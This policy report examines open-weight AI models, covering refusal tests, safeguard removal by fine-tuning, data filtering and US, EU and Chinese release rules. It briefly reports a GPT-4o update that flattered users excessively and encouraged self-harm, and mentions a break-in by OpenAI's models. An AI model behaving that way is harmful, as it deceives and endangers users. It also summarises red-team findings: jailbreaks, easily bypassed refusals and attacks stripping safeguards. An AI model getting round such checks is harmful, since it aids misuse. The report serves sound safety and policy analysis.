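GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This seems to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. The most likely explanation is how the tasks were framed. CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, whereas SaferAI gave the model work to carry out. CAISI did the same in its ten exploit tasks, and GLM-5.2 accepted all of them.

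Results can also depend on how testers access a model, since a hosted service may have filters that CAISI's own copy of GLM-5.2 lacked. Filters would normally add refusals, so they are unlikely to explain why SaferAI saw fewer refusals than CAISI did. They may help explain why Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

Tests of other open-weight models fit the same pattern:

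| Tester | Model | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 requests with a stated malicious purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-development tasks | Refused none |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks | Refused none |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Refused occasionally |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Exploit development and a simulated network attack | Safeguards did not stop it |
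| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | Offensive cyber tasks | Refused none |

Most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals were on reverse-engineering tasks, and AISI bypassed the refusals with little effort.

Reuters reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the refusal training is built into the weights, and The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that Irregular tested.

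Anthropic's researchers had similar results. Fasano and colleagues report that, in their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The Claude models' system-level safeguards may explain part of the difference.

Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that another non-profit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Safeguards can still make misuse much harder. For certain kinds of request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. This difficulty protects an open-weight model less, because one person who overcomes it can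 publish the altered copy for everyone else.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Some protections might still work after release. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviews the options and identifies two as especially important. Filtering the training data could make a release less dangerous, and auditing with full access to the weights would give a better estimate of the danger before anyone decides whether to release the model. Casper and colleagues, four of whom list AISI as an affiliation, later set out 16 open problems in five areas: training data, resistance to tampering, tests of altered models, staged release, and tracing models after release.

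A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may still know the answers, and users can recover them by editing its weights. Filtering the training data removes documents on the subject before training begins, so that the model never learns the answers. AISI tested this with the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). AISI reports that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. Casper and colleagues add that the filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

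Other attempts have had mixed results. Several studies have used filtering to reduce what models know about biological risks, but one filter applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they spent on filtering, so it is hard to tell why one attempt worked and another failed. Casper and colleagues conclude from the evidence so far that filtering lasts better when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well on narrow scientific topics, or on general tendencies such as writing abusive text. A developer may also not discover that a filter has failed until after a long training run, and might then have to retrain the model from scratch.

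Cybersecurity is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit harmful hacking without also weakening defensive work. Models can also learn these skills through practice. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Filtering the training text would not remove skills gained this way.

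Users can also supply the missing knowledge themselves. *Deep Ignorance* found that a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text that contained the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. An agent with a search tool might find the text on its own, or it might search badly, as people do in fields they don't know. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had directly tested whether large models have this problem. If they do, an amateur would still get less help from a filtered model than from an unfiltered one.

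### Making weights harder to alter

Developers can also try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. Unlearning methods train the model to lose that knowledge, and some developers include simulated attacks in the training so that the model can withstand real ones. So far these defences have been weak. UK AISI found that people could undo current methods in minutes with just dozens of training examples.

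Casper and colleagues give a somewhat higher figure, reporting that the best defences withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when other researchers attack them. The defences' developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. A step is one adjustment of the weights and can use many examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. Still, other researchers have repeatedly broken methods designed to resist tampering. Defences that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

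Even a much stronger defence might add little to an attacker's costs. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that made an attack ten times as expensive might raise its price from $5 to $50, which would hardly deter a criminal group. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, because someone who wants to teach a model about dangerous pathogens first needs good material on them. It isn't clear how much this would slow attackers down.

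Researchers can also teach the model false information about dangerous procedures, either by editing particular weights or by fine-tuning. However, the model may still answer correctly when a question is worded differently, and the change can disrupt related knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

Combining methods could help in principle, since they fail in different ways. In *Deep Ignorance*, some unlearning methods stopped a model from using dangerous information that a user supplied, which filtering could not do. But those methods did not withstand tampering. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no safeguard that could both withstand tampering and stop a model from using dangerous information supplied to it.

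### What staged access can add

Staged access lets the developer find problems while it can still fix them, but it doesn't protect the weights after publication. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was getting more than 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

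The value of staged access depends on what the developer does with the results. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused no offensive tasks. This suggests that Z.ai's two-week delay did not make the model's refusals effective, although it may have led to other improvements.

A developer could also release part of a model before releasing all of it. In split deployment, some of the model's layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server, so the developer keeps some control. But the two machines have to exchange data for every word or piece of a word, which slows the model down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the withheld layers, especially if they are only a small part of the model.

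Other techniques could let people hold a complete copy of a model that works only under certain conditions. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure machines, which many smaller developers and users can't afford. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, so a developer could distribute an encrypted model and remain the only one able to prepare inputs for it. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but GLM-5.3 is thousands of times larger, at about 744 billion. None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, and Casper and colleagues consider them only as possible steps towards one.

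### Testing altered copies

No current safeguard reliably prevents users from altering a model, so assessors need to know what it can do after it has been altered. UK AISI recommends that auditors with full access to the weights fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and then measure its abilities. This is closer to the worst case than a refusal test, and it can show whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or merely declines to share it. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

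There is no standard way to test whether users can remove a model's safeguards. When auditors try to remove them by fine-tuning, the result can depend on the training data, the number of steps and how much each step changes the weights. Attackers can also prune a model, merge it with another or store it at lower precision, and a safeguard that withstands one of these changes may fail against another. Trying every combination would be impractical, and researchers don't yet know which ones an auditor could safely skip. A failed attack therefore doesn't rule out that a better one might succeed.

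Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an agency can download them and run its own audits, as CAISI could have done with GLM-5.2. Before then, the agency needs the developer to hand over the weights or run the tests for it, because ordinary API access doesn't let an auditor make all the changes that users could make after publication.

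## Deciding which releases need review in the United States and the European Union

A test result affects a release only when someone with authority acts on it. In 2026 the United States set up a voluntary review for models with advanced cyber abilities, but officials reportedly left out open-weight models. The European Union has binding rules that exempt most open-source models from some paperwork, but not the most advanced ones.

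### The choices in a review rule

A rule can require review based on the amount of computation used to train a model or on a measured ability, such as skill at building exploits. Developers can estimate training computation before they start, so officials can learn early that a large model is coming. But computation is a poor guide to danger, because some of the biological design tools that worried NTIA were tiny compared with language models. A measured ability is more closely related to the harm, but nobody knows whether a model qualifies until someone has tested it.

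Timing matters more for open weights than for closed models, because an agency that reviews an open model after release can warn defenders but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Chinese developers have recently published weights within two weeks of announcing a model, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 took longer than that. To finish such a review before the weights are published, an agency would have to start before the announcement or persuade the developer to wait.

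A voluntary review rule is quick to set up and easy to change, but a developer with something to hide can decline review. A binding rule requires legal authority over the developer, which is difficult to establish if the company is abroad and publishes its model on a public website.

A bad result could lead to a private warning, a delay, a demand for stronger safeguards, a release limited to trusted users or a ban. Users can remove safeguards from open-weight models, so stronger ones help less. Officials could ask for a delay while software companies fix the flaws that the model can exploit. They could also ask the developer not to publish the weights, or to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, although current methods for removing it are unreliable.

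### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and must consult several other officials, including the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. NIST has a consulting role in the wider framework, but the order does not list it among those consulted on the threshold, even though it houses CAISI.

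Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners would use the model early to protect critical infrastructure, and the public release could come later. A developer that gave officials only one week of access would be within the terms.

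An open-weight developer could follow the same sequence, much as Z.ai did when it gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3. The order doesn't mention open-weight models, so it was the officials who wrote the framework who later decided to exempt them.

The review covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also rules out using its testing section to create a mandatory licence for publishing models, and it sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part or whose model does badly.

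Companies may still feel some pressure to take part. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives thought it risky to bypass the review, particularly if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. The executives had seen the government use export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

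### What officials exempted in August

On 4 August, White House officials discussed the finished framework with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The officials did not publish it, so public accounts of the exemption come from journalists' anonymous sources, who described it differently.

Reuters gave the broadest account, carried by The Business Times as *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. It reported that officials had told the companies they would not put open-weight models through the voluntary tests, and named Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples of open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), in POLITICO, also described a general exemption, citing three sources. Bloomberg's account, carried by The Straits Times as *China's open-weight AI models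 to be spared US tests, sources say*, focused on foreign companies and reported that models from Chinese rivals would not face testing. In The Wall Street Journal, Ramkumar wrote that the guidelines exempted open models made by US companies, and that voluntary submission would apply only to closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities.

These accounts are compatible if the framework covers only closed American models. Llama would then be outside it because it is open, and Kimi K3 because it is both open and Chinese. If officials later ended the exemption for open models from US companies, the framework would cover a future Llama but still not Kimi K3.

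Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports, added that open-weight models exempt at first might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

Ramkumar's sources also saw a problem with the phrase "state-of-the-art", which companies and the White House could interpret differently. They expected the most powerful models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to qualify, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. If the phrase means "about as good as the best model today", open-weight models that stay four months behind will never qualify, however dangerous they become. If the test were instead a fixed level of ability, they would qualify four months after the first closed model. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking skill had prompted much of the government's concern, but by then closed models had improved further.

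The framework was still confidential on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. OpenAI had said it submitted its Astra model. The exemption appears to have remained in place since.

On 29 September, Trump and several technology executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that each company promises to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside evaluator and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports that the signatories include the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, and that Trump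 called the commitment "morally binding". The accord may therefore bring some outside scrutiny to open-weight models that the August framework leaves out. But each company picks its own evaluator, there is no common test method, and controls that operate during deployment stop working once a user has the weights.

### The case for and against the exemption

Supporters of the exemption worry that American companies will lose ground to Chinese ones. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but the figure shows strong demand among software developers. If American companies had to wait for a review while Chinese ones published freely, more developers might build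 on Chinese models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in August that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He warned that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

A review of up to 30 days would probably do little commercial harm by itself. Moonshot's and Z.ai's models became popular even though users had to wait for the weights. Companies have more reason to fear what officials might do with the results. On the day of the White House meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to Trump complaining that American models faced "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" while Chinese models looked more predictable. They called for a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models.

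Another argument is that the United States can't control foreign developers. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models were freely available, restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. This is a good reason not to rely on Chinese developers to submit their models voluntarily to the US government. But agencies can still test Chinese models before their weights are public, as CAISI and AISI did with Kimi K3.

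The argument is weaker for American open-weight models, because officials met Meta and Nvidia on 4 August and could have asked them to take part. Whether reviewing an American model would reduce risk depends on how it compares with models that are already public. Stopping Nvidia from publishing a model slightly worse at hacking than GLM-5.3 would achieve little. But if Nvidia's model were months ahead of every other open-weight model, delaying its release could give defenders time they had not already lost to Chinese releases.

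Open-weight models are also useful to defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. This is a strong reason not to ban open-weight models, but a weaker reason to oppose a short review, because defenders would still get the model afterwards.

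The main objection to the exemption is that it focuses official attention on closed models, where developers can still correct mistakes, and leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both.

The threshold in the June order makes a blanket exemption harder to justify. Most open-weight models are not good enough at hacking to reach it, so their developers would not face review even without an exemption. The exemption affects only open-weight models capable enough to count as covered frontier models, for which review would be most useful. A rule without the exemption would still cover releases that could help attackers, without affecting small companies or ordinary research models.

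A voluntary review can be useful without blocking a release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out 20 days after the weights. In the meantime, attackers could use the model, while security teams had only the developer's account and their own tests. If officials had known the result three weeks before publication, they could have told software companies which kinds of flaw to fix first.

### What export controls can reach

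The US government also has binding powers over exports, and it has used them on AI models in two ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, can require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad, either through a general rule or through a letter to one company.

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on exporting model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions for low-risk destinations and approved users. BIS explained that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. It did not require a licence for open-weight models, described this as consistent with its general practice, and cited NTIA's 2024 report.

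Exempting weights that were already public made practical sense, because a licence lets officials decide who receives something, and they can't do that for a file anyone can download. But the rule apparently also let an American company publish secret weights without a licence, even though it would have needed one to send them to a single customer in many countries.

The control on weights never had much effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026, a new rule formally removed most of the old rule, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

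On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its closed Mythos and Fable models. Officials had reportedly heard that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and use their full hacking ability. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter, on 26 June, that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. The department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

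The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce relied partly on rules against helping foreign military intelligence services, but those rules name particular countries and the letter covered foreigners everywhere. Commerce also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS this power, which suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked it. Mayer Brown reports that one Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

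Whether or not it was legal, the letter worked because every user depended on Anthropic's servers. A similar letter to an open-weight developer would not affect copies people had already downloaded. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* lists the lack of an American off switch as one attraction of Chinese models for businesses. The June letter may therefore have made open-weight models more appealing to foreign customers, which would weaken the government's control over the AI they use.

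Export controls can still act at earlier points. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they work "only at the right chokepoints". One is the computing power needed to train the next model. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It closes a route that the Bureau of Industry and Security described in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), where a company that could not import the chips uses them remotely in another country.

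The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than companies use to train the largest models. If the rule works, it could slow future Chinese releases or make them less capable, but it will not affect GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The rule applies whether or not a company plans to publish its weights.

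The US government could also restrict dealings with foreign developers by adding them to the Entity List, which limits exports to listed companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over the copying of American models. A listing would make it harder for a developer to buy American technology, but the models it had already published would remain available.

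Requiring a licence to publish weights would be the most direct control on American developers, but it would raise a constitutional problem because the First Amendment strongly protects the right to publish without government permission. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

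### European relief for open-source models

The EU's AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. All providers have basic duties, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have additional ones. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights from the most capable models. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, unless the model poses systemic risk.

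| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the AI Office and inform companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
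| Evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion | No | No | Yes |

The EU relief therefore frees developers of open models from preparing documents and appointing a representative, but they have the same duty as developers of closed models to look for dangerous abilities. This is almost the reverse of the American arrangement, where openness matters only for models capable enough to face review.

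Many open-weight models don't qualify for the open-source exemption. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence is probably too restrictive to count as open source, in which case Moonshot must meet all the basic duties even if the model poses no systemic risk.

### The computation threshold

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The withdrawn American rule on closed weights used a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶.

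A common rule of thumb estimates training computation at six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. GLM-5.3 has about 40 billion active parameters, so training a model of that size takes roughly 240 billion operations per token. Training would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 42 trillion tokens. With 30 trillion tokens, it would use about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the threshold.

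This estimate leaves out some of the computation that the Act counts, which includes fine-tuning, producing artificial training data and other steps that improve a model before release. Having a model practise cyber tasks, as GLM-5.3's developer did, can use a lot of computation. Even so, the example shows that a leading open-weight model could fall below the threshold. Designs such as GLM-5.3's, which use only a small part of the model for each token, need less computation than older designs with the same total number of parameters.

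The European Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers factors including the model's size, training data, test results and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the European market if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but reach is hard to measure for open-weight models because businesses can download the weights without registering. Test results such as those from AISI and CAISI would probably be better evidence.

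A provider whose model is above the threshold can also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The legal definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the developer of an open-weight model could argue that it lags behind closed models. The Commission can reject this argument and has good reason to be sceptical, because criminals may be able to misuse a model even if it is several months behind the best closed one. If the Commission always accepted the argument, the Act would have the same weakness as an American test based on the state of the art.

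### Duties before and after publication

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Since developers plan their training runs in advance, the notice may come months before release. The Act's preamble calls early notice especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, because it may be harder to make the provider comply after release.

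The notice gives the AI Office time to ask what the developer has tested and how it plans to deal with the risks, but the developer doesn't need approval to publish. The AI Office must rely on persuasion and on the enforcement powers it has had since August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a smaller developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million rather than €3 million.

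Some EU duties are poorly suited to open-weight models. Providers must protect a systemic-risk model against theft, which is pointless once anyone can download the weights. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance, ends its security measures for a model when the weights become public. Providers must also report serious incidents, but an open-weight developer has no logs of how others use the model and may learn of an attack from the news. The EU therefore has to rely mainly on the duty to assess and reduce risk, which has little effect unless the developer carries it out before publication.

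The Act applies to companies outside Europe that make a model available in the EU, including by offering it for download. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both came out after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so if either has systemic risk, its developer has the full set of duties. Collecting a fine from a company with little business in Europe could be difficult. A developer could also state clearly that it does not offer a model for use in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for the European market takes on the provider's duties. That might discourage European businesses from using the model, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading it.

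People who alter a model usually have no duties as providers. Under the guidelines, someone becomes the provider of a new model only if the changes use more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning a model of GLM-5.3's size on 100 million tokens would take around 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result will therefore almost never reach it, although the altered copy may be more dangerous than the original.

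## China's registration and licensing of model exports

Most leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the Chinese government is well placed to block their publication. The American review framework reportedly leaves these models out, and the EU lets developers publish without prior approval. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed a stricter rule in Announcement 48, which would require developers to get a licence before sending the weights of certain large models abroad, including by publishing them. But the ministries promised almost immediate licences for open-source releases, so the government might record more releases than it prevents.

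### What the draft proposes

China has had a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports since 2001. Restricted technologies need an export licence. Companies can export other technologies freely but must register the contract, according to Global Times' *China updates tech export control catalogue*.

Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. For AI alone, Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements.

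The AI bans cover some systems that generate malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, as well as large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law. They also cover high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems. According to Akin, the technologies that would need a licence include the weights of certain large models, AI tools that find software flaws, some chip designs and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

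The ministries took comments until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as a proposal. The bans and licences were therefore not yet in force, but a temporary registration requirement had applied since 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register transfers of any of the 40 technologies beforehand and also register transfers that were already under way.

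### How the tests for large models combine

Press accounts differ on which models would need a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that a licence would be required for models that either rank among the world's top ten or have both training on "important data" and at least two trillion parameters. On that reading, a model with three trillion parameters but no important data would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten. Shivam instead described the data test and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for requiring a licence.

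Closer readings of the draft support Shivam. Jincheng Tongda & Neal worked from the announcement's annex and treat computation, size and ranking as alternatives. So do National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) and ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology. A developer would need a licence to export a model's core technology if the model met any one of these tests:

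- training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten when the developer exports it.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for training or running the model efficiently. A model that meets none of the three tests could still need a licence under a separate entry for models trained on important data. China's cyberspace regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. This entry applies even if the data stay in China, because it covers the model trained on them.

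The important-data entry has two exceptions. The first is for data that people can lawfully obtain from public sources. The second is for models in which important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data. For a model trained on 40 trillion tokens, that would be 40 billion tokens, if officials measured the share in tokens. To use the second exception, the developer must also take security measures, ensure that the model doesn't reproduce the important data, and show that the data did not substantially improve the ability to develop core technology in the field concerned. Neither exception would exempt a model that met any of the other three tests.

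The computation and size tests can give different answers for the same model. Consider one with 2.5 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for each token, trained on 40 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but less than a quarter of China's. The model would still need a Chinese licence because it has more than two trillion parameters. To reach China's computation threshold as well, the developer would have to train it on about 167 trillion tokens. If the developer reduced the model to 1.9 trillion total parameters and kept 100 billion active, training would take the same computation but the model would fall below the size threshold. ChinaTalk warns that companies might design models to stay just under the limit.

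For now, the size test affects more Chinese models than the computation test. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk estimated that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and found no released Chinese model above 10²⁶ as of 20 October. It found four with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* gives about three trillion parameters for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced a few days later, so that model also qualifies. Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters.

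But GLM-5.3, which CAISI judged the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks, has well under half the parameters the size test would require. It would need a licence only if it met the ranking test or fell under another entry, such as the one for tools that find software flaws.

The ranking test is the hardest to apply. According to ChinaTalk, it refers to public evaluations by major testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, without naming any. The measures include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. A model might qualify by ranking in the top ten on just one of them, so the test could include models that are popular because they are cheap. A new model has no usage record at launch, but its developer can build one by offering the model online before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi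 K3.1 Pro.

### Online services and open releases

A model that meets one of these tests would not always need a licence. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces MOFCOM's explanation that the requirement depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table applies that explanation and National Law Review's analysis to a model on the restricted list.

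| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users from China through an API, app or website | No technology-export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No licence, but the draft does not define "lightweight" |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer | Licence |
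| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, with automatic approval promised |
| Shares weights that are already public | No licence |

Online services are outside the proposed controls because customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. A company that copies the weights to a data centre in another country has exported them, even if its customers use only an API. Chinese laws on personal data and network security would still apply to online services.

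National Law Review notes that the exemption for public technology doesn't cover a first release, because the weights are not yet public. The July publication of Kimi K3 would therefore not exempt the new weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to publish their largest models before the final rules take effect, because the controls would then never apply to those weights.

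The exemption could also encourage companies to publish a model's weights before sharing them with foreign cloud providers. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that the rules might delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud providers. A developer that wanted a foreign cloud company to offer its model on launch day would need a licence to send it the unpublished weights. If the developer published the weights first, the cloud company could download them like anyone else.

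How much the rules slow an open release depends on what MOFCOM means by an automatic licence. The ministry says companies could essentially export as soon as they filed, but Colville told the newspaper it was unclear what this would mean in practice. The ministries have not yet defined the procedure or who would be eligible. Under the existing rules, a company that wants to export a restricted technology must get a letter of intent before starting substantive negotiations, then apply for the licence itself. An open release involves no negotiations, so that process doesn't suit it.

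The draft treats publication more leniently than a private transfer. Sending restricted weights to one foreign hospital would require an ordinary licence, while publishing the same weights for anyone to use, including criminals, would qualify for an automatic one. The withdrawn American rule on model weights had a similar inconsistency. The Chinese version makes little sense as protection against misuse, but it fits MOFCOM's other stated aim of encouraging open source. Models trained on core data would be an exception, because exporting them would be illegal.

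### The first registrations

Exporters must register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license Chinese technology for use abroad, or let a foreign party gain ownership or control of technology in China. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) can require registration in other situations. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

According to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a company registering an export gives details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value. Weights published online have no single recipient or destination, but ChinaTalk notes that the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases. National Law Review describes registration as a filing, not an approval.

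On 22 October, six days after the requirement began, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. It said they had also completed the procedures for open-sourcing their technology and authorising its use overseas. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) and Reuters both called this an approval. Reuters got no immediate reply from DeepSeek or MiniMax.

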